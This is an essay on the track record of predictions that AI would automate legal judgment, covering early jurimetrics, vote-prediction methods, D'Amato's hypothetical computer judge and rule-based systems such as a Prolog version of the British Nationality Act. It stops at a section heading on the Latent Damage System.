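# The track record of predictions that AI would automate legal judgment

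## What judging a case involves, and how to score a forecast about it

Legal judgment is the work of deciding a dispute: finding the facts, choosing and interpreting the law, applying it, giving reasons and issuing a result that binds the parties. Since the late 1940s, lawyers, computer scientists, economists and government officials have forecast that machines would do this work, and others have replied that machines never could. Early programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Later ones compared a new case with old ones, or estimated from past decisions which side would win. The language models of the 2020s can read the papers in a case and write an opinion. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) looked at practice in several countries and found none in which AI has replaced human judges.

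The forecasters were not necessarily wrong, because many of them predicted something less than a machine replacing a judge. Sorting out who predicted what requires a fairly exact idea of what a judge does, and a case about an unpaid bill is enough to show this.

### One unpaid invoice

A contractor retiles a customer's bathroom for $8,000 and sends an invoice. Their contract gives the customer 30 days to pay and requires the contractor to work "in a workmanlike manner". Within weeks a third of the floor tiles come loose, and the customer refuses to pay anything. The contractor sues, saying the tiles lifted because a pipe he never touched was leaking under the floor.

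The judge has to find the facts before applying the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded." Here, two witnesses disagree about the pipe. The photographs show damp but not when it began, and an expert reports too little adhesive under some of the tiles. The judge must decide whom to believe, and whether the contractor's account is more likely than not to be true.

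She also has to decide which law applies. The contract's own terms cover most of the dispute, but a consumer statute may override them, and an earlier appeal decision may limit what a customer can withhold when only part of the work is bad. Next she has to interpret the wording. "Workmanlike" might require only the quality of work an ordinary tiler produces, or it might also require the tiler to check for damp before laying anything. Suppose she decides it means ordinary quality, with no duty to check. She then applies that standard to her findings and holds the contractor responsible only for one corner where he used too little adhesive, which will cost $1,500 to put right.

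The judge orders the customer to pay $6,500 and gives her reasons, so that he knows why he lost most of the argument and an appeal court can check her work. If he ignores the order, the contractor can ask the court's officers to enforce it. A retired judge, a law professor or a clever neighbour could have reached the same figure by the same reasoning, but the customer could have ignored their opinion.

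Even this leaves out part of what judges do. The Australian law professor Tania Sourdin notes in *Judge v Robot?* (2018) that they also manage cases, help parties settle and explain the law to the public. A forecast that machines will "replace judges" may or may not include all of those tasks. Still, the invoice case is much closer to the courts' ordinary work than any famous constitutional case. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich write in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007) that trial courts handle about 98% of the roughly 35 million cases that American state and federal courts resolve each year.

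### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

The 30-day limit is a rule, which means that the result is fixed once certain facts are present. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The other contract term, "in a workmanlike manner", is a standard, which calls for an evaluation, as an instruction to drive reasonably would.

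Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analysed the choice between rules and standards in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because someone has to supply their content case by case. This largely explains why early builders of legal software preferred rules: the lawmaker had already done the evaluating. Kaplow also separated the question of whether a law is a rule or a standard from whether it is simple or complex, and forecasters should have done the same. A pension formula with two hundred conditions is still a rule, and a conventional program can apply it easily even though a clerk would find it tedious. The same program can't apply a one-word standard like "workmanlike" until someone specifies what counts as workmanlike.

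Rules can also be hard to apply. Hart's example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which lawyers call open texture. He argued that deduction cannot settle these cases, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". That decision can be rational, but it rests on some view of what the law ought to be.

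The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core was less settled than it looked. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether a rule applied without asking what it was for. On Hart's view, a program could decide the clear cases from the text alone and pass the doubtful ones to a person, whereas on Fuller's it would have to take the rule's purpose into account even to identify which cases are clear.

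*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart was instead criticizing many of his contemporaries, who he thought had focused so much on hard appeals that they mistook the penumbra for the whole of the law. Disputes that reach a court are a skewed sample, since people seldom pay lawyers to argue over what is obvious. Schauer quotes the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1930 that litigated cases stand to the mass of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". A program could therefore handle nearly every application of a rule and still be of little use in the few that people litigate.

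David Turner turned Hart's park example into an online game that asks players whether each of a series of objects breaks the rule, and Dan Luu analysed the answers in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*. The 36,902 players gave 9,432 different sets of answers. A popular comment on the game called the answers "crystal-clear", but 11.7% of players chose the set its writer had in mind, which was the most common. The next two sets differed from each other only over a disused tank in a war memorial, a case much like Fuller's truck. These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two players who split on a single question count as disagreeing, and the players had no precedent to follow or colleagues to consult. However, the rule was short and came with instructions on how to read it, and most of the players came from one fairly homogeneous website, which should have reduced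 disagreement.

### Formalism and realism

Lawyers have two standard accounts of how the judge decides the tile case. Formalism holds that the law determines the decision, so once she has found the facts and identified the governing rule, the result follows. Realism, which grew up in American law schools and courts in the early twentieth century, holds that policy, sympathy and other influences also shape the decision. These might include her own experience of having a bathroom retiled. In the strong version of realism, she reaches a result by hunch and finds the reasons afterwards.

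Neither account fits the evidence very well. Guthrie and colleagues, who ran experiments on trial judges, concluded that judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it by deliberating, which partly supports both accounts. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study argues that contrasting the two has distorted American debate about judges, partly because it makes the realists seem more radical than they were. It seems best to treat the two accounts as ends of a range.

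Forecasters tend to lean on one or the other without saying so. Someone who expects a machine to judge because it can reason from rules assumes a good deal of formalism, while someone who expects to forecast decisions from the judge's record and the type of claimant assumes a good deal of realism. The second forecaster could succeed completely with a system that uses no legal rules. The assumption also affects what counts as success. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent in a simulated appeal where federal judges had leaned towards the sympathetic defendant. A formalist and a realist will disagree about whether the model or the judges decided the case better.

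### Predicting, advising, drafting, deciding

If the contractor's lawyer gives the papers to a program before suing over the invoice, and the program puts the contractor's chance of winning at 70%, it has made an outcome prediction. It can do this without weighing the evidence about the pipe. It may only have learned that contractors with written contracts usually win.

The judge could instead use the program herself. It might advise her that the claim will probably succeed for most of the money, but she remains free to disagree. Sourdin describes a Mexican system of this type, Expertius, which advises judges and clerks on whether a plaintiff qualifies for a pension.

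The program may instead draft the whole decision, including findings and reasons, for the judge to review and sign. This is called having a human in the loop. The term covers everything from a judge who rewrites every paragraph to one who signs forty drafts in a morning, and their published decisions may look the same.

The order may instead go out without a person's approval, and the customer has to pay. However accurate a program is, it needs legal authority to issue such an order, usually from a statute but sometimes from the parties' own agreement. Legislators have sometimes granted this authority through a legal fiction. Sourdin notes that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the department's Secretary, though in 2018 she was unsure how such a provision would fare in litigation.

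Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the next. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre 2026), a review of research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether its advice changes what judges decide. A tool can predict well, and better than people do, without changing judges' decisions.

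People often conflate these tasks when they talk about the future. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a study of imagined futures for generative AI in legal disputes, puts "AI judge" and "pre-trial case assessment" in the same category, though it notes how much the degree of automation varied. A better-known example is an interview with John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, which the *New York Times* reported in 2017. The interviewer asked whether he could foresee a day when smart machines would assist with courtroom fact-finding or even judicial decision-making. "It's a day that's here," Roberts said. The question allowed for two readings of his answer. He was right if he meant that some judges were already looking at risk scores when they sentenced people, but he would have been badly wrong if he meant that machines were deciding cases.

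### Marking a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a record of who said what, when, and by what date it was supposed to happen. The record should also show whether the forecast is about capability, meaning what a machine will be able to do, or adoption, meaning what courts, agencies or parties will let it do. Some famous statements are not forecasts of either kind. The law professor Anthony D'Amato's computer judge of 1977 was a thought experiment. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* reports that a European association of administrative judges declared in its Ljubljana Statement of May 2025 that "AI should never replace human judges". That is a claim about what ought to happen, so the appointment of a robot judge would not refute it.

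Forecasts about capability and adoption should be scored separately because people can be wrong about them in opposite directions. In an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Economic indicators are only a rough proxy for adoption, but a single score for "AI forecasts" would have averaged the two errors and made the forecasters' judgment look good.

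With the record made, the forecast gets one of four marks.

| Mark | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The event happened by the stated date, or happened at all if the forecaster gave none |
| Met late | The event happened, but after the stated date |
| Not met | The date passed without the event, or the forecaster said "never" and it happened |
| Impossible to score | The wording is too loose, the evidence is missing, the claim has no date and nothing has happened yet, or the claim was not a prediction |

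A forecast whose date has not arrived stays open unless the event has already happened. The table has an asymmetry that no scoring scheme can remove, because an undated forecast that something will happen can be proved right but never wrong, and the opposite is true of a forecast that it will never happen.

Whether a forecast can be scored depends on its wording. Sourdin wrote in 2018 that "more sophisticated Judge AI is probable within the next decade". This is a capability forecast with a deadline of 2028, and the language models that now decide simulated appeals have met it early, although being "more sophisticated" than the systems of 2018 was a low standard. She also wrote that technology may replace people altogether in some simple court decisions, which can't be scored because "may" is compatible with any outcome. Roberts's 2023 prediction that "human judges will be around for a while"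 is an adoption forecast that looks sound, but it can't be scored either because it doesn't specify how long.

"Met late" needs its own row because counting late predictions as correct can inflate a forecaster's record. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* examines the claim that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Of his 147 predictions, 115 supposedly came true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Counting those 12 as wrong lowers the rate to 78%, which still depends on who judged the predictions.

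Even careful scoring has limits. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more, because so many were too vague to judge and the information needed to check even the precise ones was often hard to find. Forecasts about judges have both problems, and many also give no date.

Selection is probably the worse problem. People quote the professor who predicted the end of judges more than the one who expected slightly better search tools, so the forecasts that survive in print are bolder than the forecasts people made, and very likely less accurate. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this in *The track record of futurists seems fine* by having researchers score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose fame didn't depend on having been right. Nobody has an equivalent list for law. The percentage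 of legal forecasts that came true would therefore mean very little, and an assessment has to rely on individual cases instead.

Hardly anyone who predicts that machines will "replace" judges says which of the judge's tasks they mean, in what share of cases, or whether a person still signs the decision. In Sourdin's scheme, a "replacement technology" takes over an activity people used to carry out, and a video call that stands in for a face-to-face hearing can qualify. By that definition, the replacement of courtroom practice was well under way in 2018, even though human judges still conducted the hearings.

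## The first forecasts, 1949 to 1977

In *Jurimetrics* (1949), the Minneapolis lawyer Lee Loevinger asked, "Why should not a machine be constructed to decide lawsuits?" New machines could already solve differential equations, and he thought they could handle as many variables as a lawsuit had. But lawyers, unlike scientists, had no numbers or symbols to put into them. Most legal terms were "vague verbalizations" that a judge chose after reaching a result. On this view, the judge in the tile case has already decided against the contractor when she calls the work unworkmanlike, so a machine that has to be told whether the work was workmanlike cannot decide the case itself.

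Loevinger, a realist in the strong sense, brought up the machine judge to embarrass lawyers who believed that logic decides cases. If they were right, somebody ought to be able to build one, but he was not forecasting that anyone would. He wanted "jurimetrics", his word for the scientific study of legal problems. His agenda included testing lie detection, compiling statistics on individual judges and finding out whether negligence law makes people more careful. It included business machines only for keeping public records.

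Twelve years later, Loevinger did make forecasts. He was then head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and he gave a speech with the same main title, *Jurimetrics* (Loevinger, 1961), to a committee of the American Bar Association on electronic data retrieval. He observed that some people now expected a machine that would answer legal questions, or at least predict decisions with reasonable accuracy. He called such hopes "unfounded and equally doomed to frustration". His forecast about answering legal questions is marked "not met", because language models do this every day. His forecast about predicting decisions is harder to mark, since he didn't say what accuracy would be reasonable.

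Loevinger's forecast about searching legal documents by telephone was much more accurate. He expected a few regional computer centres to hold the documents, and law offices to search them over a telephone line with a device little bigger than an electric typewriter. He was confident this would happen, writing "when (and I do not say if)". Commercial legal databases worked in roughly this way in the 1970s.

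### Machines to help the judge

Most of the other early forecasts were about helping judges or lawyers, and the forecasters usually made this clear. In 1958 Lucien Mehl, of the École nationale d'administration in Paris, spoke at a conference on the mechanisation of thought processes at Teddington, near London. According to the Law Gazette's *Notes of the month*, he described a machine that could help find legal sources, develop an argument, prepare the judge's decision and check that the solution was coherent.

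If that report is accurate, Mehl's capability forecast has been met, but its parts arrived decades apart, starting with search. *Judicial Decision Making and Computers* (Harris, 1967) surveyed more than a dozen American retrieval projects, including one at the University of Pittsburgh that stored the full text of statutes on magnetic tape. In a test of six searches, the Pittsburgh system found 177 references that researchers judged relevant, while searching by hand found 72. Useful drafts of a judge's decision came only with language models, some sixty years after Teddington. Because the forecast had no date, it would count as met however long this took, which is a good reason not to give its success much weight.

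Harris quotes the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who worried in 1955 that much research on decisions showed a desire "to abolish discretion on the part of the chooser" and replace it with a machine-like routine. Lasswell was describing what researchers wanted and didn't predict that they would get it, so his remark can't be scored as a forecast.

Reed Lawlor, a patent attorney, came closer to describing what exists now. "The day should come, when it will come I don't know," he said in a passage that Harris takes from a 1962 book. A user would give a set of facts to a machine that held cases, rules of law and rules of reasoning. The machine would set out, step by step, how one might reach a conclusion, sometimes with a probability attached, and the user would decide whether it was right. Language models have fulfilled this forecast, although they have no separately stored rules of reasoning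 like those Lawlor imagined.

Harris predicted that computers would "someday" give judges access to all legal materials, a rapid analysis of each possible approach with the probability that it was correct, and a simulation of society showing how each possible decision would affect people's behaviour. The first two have largely happened. No judge has anything like the third, but that prediction can't be scored because Harris gave no date.

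He also argued that computers could "undoubtedly" decide routine cases, citing the judge Benjamin Cardozo's estimate that nine-tenths or more of the cases before a court are predetermined. The estimate supports his argument less than it seems to, because a case can be routine in law and still depend on disputed facts, as the unpaid invoice case does.

### Adding up the facts of a case

The most technical early work tried to predict court decisions, most often in cases about the right to a lawyer. The US Supreme Court held in *Betts v. Brady* (1942) that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every defendant who couldn't afford one. Whether a defendant should have had one depended on the facts of his case, such as his age and the seriousness of the charge. The Court decided a series of these cases over the next two decades, and most legal commentators thought the results had become close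 to arbitrary.

The political scientist Fred Kort thought Supreme Court decisions followed a pattern, and in a 1957 article he described a mathematical method for predicting them. He started with cases the Court had already decided and listed the facts that seemed to matter. He then used a formula to give each fact a numerical weight, based on how the Court had decided the cases in which it appeared. To predict a later case, he added up the weights of the facts present and compared the total with a threshold that separated the defendants who had won from those who had lost.

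To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the earlier cases give a weight of 40 to a defendant under 18, 30 to a charge that carries the death penalty and 20 to a trial judge who never mentioned lawyers. Past winners all scored above 50 and past losers below it. A 16-year-old whose judge never mentioned lawyers scores 60, so he is predicted to win. An adult facing the death penalty whose judge did mention them scores 30 and is predicted to lose. The method only predicts outcomes and gives no reason why youth should count for more than the death penalty.

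Kort offered the right-to-counsel cases as evidence that his method could predict decisions correctly. They were a fairly weak test, because the Court had already decided them. Loevinger called this "postdiction". It can be a fair check if the analyst keeps the later cases out of the calculation, but having read them may still influence which facts the analyst chooses to list.

When there are nearly as many facts to weigh as there are past cases, some set of weights will usually reproduce every past decision, even if the judges decided at random. A good fit to old cases is therefore not much evidence of a pattern. The economist Franklin Fisher criticized Kort's mathematics in a 1958 article subtitled "The Use and Abuse of Quantitative Methods".

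Lawlor instead assumed, as Harris describes it, that each judge was consistent and had a "personal equation" linking combinations of facts to that judge's votes. The equation was meant to predict votes, not explain them, so it could reflect the judge's education, biases and policy views without identifying any of them. Lawlor worked out his first equations by hand with edge-notched cards, which took about 150 hours. He later automated the analysis on an IBM 7090 computer, and the National Science Foundation gave him $71,800 to continue.

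In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court unanimously overruled *Betts* and held that states must provide a lawyer for any poor defendant facing a serious charge. The facts that Kort had weighed no longer mattered. By then he was using a more elaborate method based on formal logic, and he acknowledged that it could not have predicted the overruling. The method was based on how the Court had applied the *Betts* rule, and nothing in those cases indicated that the Court was about to abandon it.

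Lawlor did predict the result. He looked at how the justices who would hear *Gideon* had voted in the past, since most of the judges behind the older decisions had died or retired. The political scientist Glendon Schubert, whom Harris quotes, added that the correct prediction was made "by Lawlor, not his computer". The result wasn't very hard to predict. Twenty-two state attorneys general had asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, and a lawyer who followed the case could have made the same guess without a computer.

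The episode took place while the law professor Hans Baade was editing *Jurimetrics* (1963), a special issue of Law and Contemporary Problems that included papers by Loevinger, Kort and Schubert and one on cybernetics and Soviet law. In his *Foreword*, Baade (1963) drew the uncomfortable lesson that a prediction can fail because the court changes course or succeed because the court starts following it, and that neither result would show that the analyst had understood the law. If the justices had read Kort and Lawlor and been impressed, they might have adopted the pattern as their test, which would have fixed the law to a description of their own past behaviour.

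Baade suspected that prediction in a fast-changing legal system might never become a teachable skill. He thought experienced advocates predict well, but through practice and observation that they can't pass on. A rigid system, in his view, would be easy to predict, but nobody would need the analysis. This argument seems to oversimplify, because much of the law is neither rigid nor changing fast. But it does explain why accuracy on one line of cases over one period is weak evidence of accuracy on the next.

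In a 1961 speech, Loevinger raised the more practical objection that these researchers were predicting the wrong thing. He estimated that fewer than a quarter of the potential lawsuits that reached lawyers' offices were filed, that about 20% of filed cases went to trial, and that fewer than 10% of those went to judgment and appeal. Together, these estimates imply that less than half of one percent of potential lawsuits reached appeal. He admitted that his figures were rough, but the point holds even if they are several times too low. Kort studied appeals, which came with a settled record of the facts, while lawyers mostly need predictions before the facts are settled.

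### Teaching a machine to argue

Work on predicting decisions still left out the legal reasoning behind them. In *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Thomas Headrick, a lawyer, reported that nobody had yet tried to write a program that used complex techniques of legal reasoning. They blamed misunderstanding on both sides. Lawyers saw the computer as a storehouse for documents, while computer scientists thought lawyers were looking for the correct answer. A lawyer usually starts with the result the client wants and looks for an argument that supports it.

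Their example was an old Massachusetts case in which a customer had dropped the Boston Ice Company for a rival. Boston Ice bought the rival and continued the deliveries without telling him, and he refused to pay when he found out. A lawyer for the company might argue that delivering the ice was an offer and using it was an acceptance. She might then find a case that treated a water company's deliveries this way. But a householder has no other water supplier, whereas this customer had chosen to leave Boston Ice. So she might argue instead that the rival's contract had passed to Boston Ice, and go back to her client for facts to support this.

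Buchanan and Headrick found four thought processes in this work:

- linking facts to rules, and rules to the result the client wants;
- recognising which facts are relevant;
- choosing between rules that conflict;
- finding analogies.

Buchanan and Headrick pointed to DENDRAL, a program Buchanan had helped write, which worked out the structure of chemical molecules from laboratory data by generating possible answers and testing them. They hoped that joint research "could" lead to machine methods for parts of legal reasoning. Researchers soon began building such programs, but the hope can't be scored as a prediction because "could", like "may", expresses only a possibility.

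Buchanan and Headrick also made a firmer claim, that the demand for an intelligent system to aid lawyers "cannot be met unless lawyers themselves are able to articulate their methods". This was reasonable in 1970, because DENDRAL's builders had got their rules by questioning chemists. Buchanan and Headrick expected lawyers to find the same questioning uncomfortable. The claim turned out to be wrong and is marked "not met", because language models learned to draft legal arguments from large amounts of text, while lawyers can articulate their methods little better than before.

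### D'Amato's computer judge

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, gave the most detailed early account of a machine that decides cases. It was a thought experiment, and he called the issue hypothetical and his purpose "jurisprudential and theoretical". He wanted to know what people would gain or lose if the law, rather than the judge, really determined every result.

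D'Amato began with two premises. The first was that legal theorists had succeeded in making the law completely determinable, so that some procedure settled even the hardest case from existing materials. The second was that replacing the judge with a computer would reduce human discretion to zero. He said he was assuming this without trying to prove it. He also ruled out programs that imitated discretion with random numbers, so his machine would always give the same decision on the same facts.

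An operator would type in the facts, and the machine would return a number. A positive number meant the plaintiff won, a negative number meant the defendant won, and the size showed how strongly the law supported the winner. A score of 0.476 was a fairly comfortable win for the plaintiff, while −0.77 was a heavy defeat. Any score near zero was a close case, and D'Amato suggested that a higher court might review every result between −0.05 and 0.05.

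The number would come from multiple regression, a standard statistical technique. Researchers would read thousands of past cases and record perhaps fifty facts in each, with the winner coded as +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. In its simplest form, the calculation is

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it is absent. The program chooses the weights b so that the scores come as close as possible to the recorded results, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as it can. This is close to Kort's method, with a threshold of zero. What had been a prediction of the court's decision has become the decision.

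D'Amato took a score of 0.476 to measure legal support for the plaintiff, but the regression measures how closely the facts resemble those of cases that past plaintiffs won. The two are the same only if past judges followed the law. He argued that the machine would have no biases unless somebody programmed them in, and that researchers could leave out facts such as how deferential a litigant was. But if earlier judges favoured deferential litigants, the past results already reflect that preference, and the regression can pick it up through any recorded fact that tends to accompany deference. His first premise obscures this problem because it assumes that the law was there to be found all along.

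Under D'Amato's proposal, people would still find the facts. "No computer presently envisaged can determine truth or falsity of real world events," he wrote. A jury could answer specific factual questions and the machine would apply the law. More often, each side's lawyer would type in what they hoped to prove, see the score and decide whether to continue. Words like "negligent" mix law with fact, and he thought either the machine or the jury could decide such questions. In the tile case, the machine would have little left to decide if a person judged whether the work was workmanlike.

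D'Amato proposed starting with questions that courts settle before the merits of a case, such as whether a court has jurisdiction or which state's law applies when an accident crosses a border. His argument was about cost. One side nearly always has the weaker case and gains by arguing over procedure until the other side is exhausted. The other side has to argue back, and the public pays. He thought few people would much mind if a machine made an occasional mistake about jurisdiction, and most would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to a perfect one. He would not start with criminal trials, where juries sometimes acquit against the law, which a computer could never do.

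D'Amato saw several drawbacks to letting a machine decide cases. The largest was that new decisions would only reflect old ones, so changes in the law would have to come from legislatures or the highest court. He discussed a 1965 Wisconsin case in which the court abandoned a long line of precedent because applying Nebraska's law to a car accident there would have offended Wisconsin's public policy. As with *Gideon*, a machine trained on the earlier cases would have got it wrong. D'Amato replied that the court might have been unfair to the insurer, and that a legislature could always pass a new rule. Even so, he limited the machine's authority by having it produce a second score for public policy and leaving the final decision to a reviewing judge.

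In the closest thing the article has to a forecast, D'Amato expected computers to have their main effect before trial, as "a glorified set of law books", and not to decide many cases on the merits. Many lawyers now use AI in roughly this way, but he was describing what would happen under an imaginary system, so it would be generous to count this as a forecast that came true.

Critics challenged the premises of these forecasts. Jakob (1978), in *Denkmaschine kontra Richter*, considered it unrealistic to replace judges with computers because the law would have to change radically first, though he thought computers could already help judges. Nothing so far contradicts him, but his claim can't be scored because it has no date. Smith (1998), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, thought that even D'Amato's question rested on two "common delusions". One was that intelligence can exist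 without a human body, and the other was that people can express all thought in a language precise enough for calculation. The second charge is a little unfair to D'Amato, who had said he was only assuming that law is determinable. The first has aged badly as a practical objection. Smith complained that no computer could manage language as well as a two-year-old, but programs without bodies now write judicial opinions.

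### Wisdom and evidence

D'Amato was partly replying to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that we "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

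Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes reach correct ones, in a passage that Moor (1979) quotes at length in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A computer has no body and no fear of death, so it can't share the position of a defendant on trial for his life. This objection is about what ought to happen, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

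D'Amato replied that Weizenbaum was ignoring cost. Most people couldn't afford a psychotherapist, so their choice was between a computer and no help. He compared Weizenbaum's attitude with "let them eat cake", and complained that Weizenbaum had called computer therapy unwise without showing that it did harm. This argument is good for therapy but, as D'Amato recognised, much weaker for courts, because the parties don't pay the judge and small claims are already fairly cheap to bring. He therefore had to look for a part of the law where argument was expensive and mistakes mattered little.

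James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that both enthusiasts and critics were claiming to know too much. He argued that we have to test how well a computer can perform an intellectual task, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. He also separated the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Many people could make a president's decisions, for example, but only the president has the authority to do so. This is essentially the difference between forecasting what computers will be able to do and forecasting whether people will adopt them.

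A draughts program can be tested by whether it wins, and its reasons hardly matter. Judges are harder to test because people disagree about which decisions are correct, so Moor suggested checking the justifications as well. He pointed to MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor wrote that a computer might one day justify its legal decisions with detailed precedents or even "a superb philosophical theory of justice", and that experts might then reasonably rate it as highly as a human judge. He said only that Weizenbaum had not shown this to be impossible, and did not predict that it would happen.

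Loevinger's earlier point is a problem for this test. If judges choose their legal terms after reaching a result, a good written justification shows that the writer can justify a result, but it may show little about how the writer reached it. Moor also allowed examiners to look inside the program, but he thought strong performance could be enough without such an inspection. We generally trust competent people on the same basis.

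After competence, his second question was whether using the computer would serve people's goals better than using a person, which might depend on boredom, danger or lives saved as well as accuracy. He would never let computers decide what people's basic goals should be. Because nobody can sue a computer, he thought the people who gave it a decision had a duty to keep asking what it could do and how anyone knew. He imagined a company announcing that its computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer had only listed the employees with the least seniority.

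## Rule-based systems and the legal expert system

Buchanan and Headrick had argued that a machine could not help lawyers reason until lawyers explained how they reasoned. Statutes seemed to avoid this problem, because a legislature has already written the rules down. A programmer could translate the text into a form a computer could follow, and users could type in the facts. By the early 1980s people called such programs expert systems, a term that also covered programs whose rules came from interviews with specialists.

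### How a statute becomes a program

The best-known translation is of the British Nationality Act 1981, which sets out who is a British citizen. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London wrote the Act in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. They chose it partly because it was controversial and had no case law yet in the summer of 1983.

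Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom once the Act was in force, which it was from 1 January 1983. In plain notation, with letters for the blanks, the rule is:

- X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1) **if** X was born in the UK on D, **and** D is 1 January 1983 or later, **and** X had a qualifying parent on D.
- X had a qualifying parent on D **if** P is X's mother or father, **and** on D P was either a citizen or settled in the UK.

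Prolog works backwards through rules like these. To prove that somebody is a citizen, it tries to prove each condition in turn, and it prompts the user whenever no rule or stored fact settles one.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and is still alive, which satisfies the first two conditions. The program then prompts for the name of Peter's father, and the user can type "why" to see the rule it is working on. The father is William, born in the UK in 1952. That is too early for section 1(1), so the program tries section 11(1), which gave citizenship to people who, just before the Act took effect, were "citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies" with a right to live in Britain. The user confirms that William was one of them. William was therefore a citizen when Peter was born,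 so Peter became one at birth. After checking that Peter has not since renounced or lost his citizenship, the program returns yes, and it lists every step if the user types "how".

Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, a version with about 150 rules was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete Act came to about 500 rules and needed four times as much memory, but by 1986 they had not moved it to a larger machine.

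The translation went by trial and error, because later sections kept forcing changes to the rules written for earlier ones. Under section 50, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children. Under section 47, a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Whether somebody was a "parent" therefore depended on the date, and Sadri had to change every rule that used the word. Sergot and colleagues admit that, with hundreds of rules in place, it was largely luck whether a change was easy.

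Exceptions caused a subtler problem because Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This works for most exceptions, since the program can apply the general rule unless it knows of an exception. But section 1(2) says that a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. In a straightforward translation, the program searches for a qualifying parent, finds none because the parents are unknown, and concludes that there wasn't one. It then refuses citizenship to the babies the section was meant to protect. The group fixed this by requiring the program to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified before it could refuse citizenship.

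For vague terms such as "good character", the British Nationality Act program assumed that the condition was met and gave a qualified answer, for instance that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The COHUBICOL project points out in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* that this leaves the user to interpret the term, although only courts and tribunals can do so with authority.

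### TAXMAN and the meaning of income

The American legal scholar L. Thorne McCarty described his program TAXMAN in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977. It applied the US tax rules on corporate reorganisations, which let shareholders put off paying tax on a deal if it fits one of several definitions. One definition requires a company to acquire control of another solely in exchange for its own voting shares. McCarty represented companies as networks of facts about who owned which shares, and each type of reorganisation as a pattern of transfers. TAXMAN looked for the pattern in the facts of a case.

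This worked because Congress had defined a reorganisation in terms of shares and transfers. Nobody had done the same for "income", the word at issue in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920). Myrtle Macomber owned 2,200 shares in an oil company that issued its shareholders one new share for every two they held. She received 1,100 more shares but still owned the same fraction of the company. The government taxed the new shares as income. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they were not income, because she had gained nothing she didn't already own. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, argued that the company could have paid cash and let shareholders buy the new shares with it, and everybody agreed that cash dividends were taxable.

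A program like TAXMAN can describe every share in this transaction and still be unable to decide the case, because the two sides agreed on the facts and disagreed about what "income" should mean. In a successor, TAXMAN II, McCarty tried representing a concept as a clear example and the changes that turn it into other examples. The government's argument starts from a cash dividend and changes it slightly, while the taxpayer's starts from shares that have only risen in value. A program can set out both arguments, but it has no rule for choosing between them. This method is much closer to arguing from precedent, as the later program HYPO did, than to applying a statute.

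### The Latent Damage System

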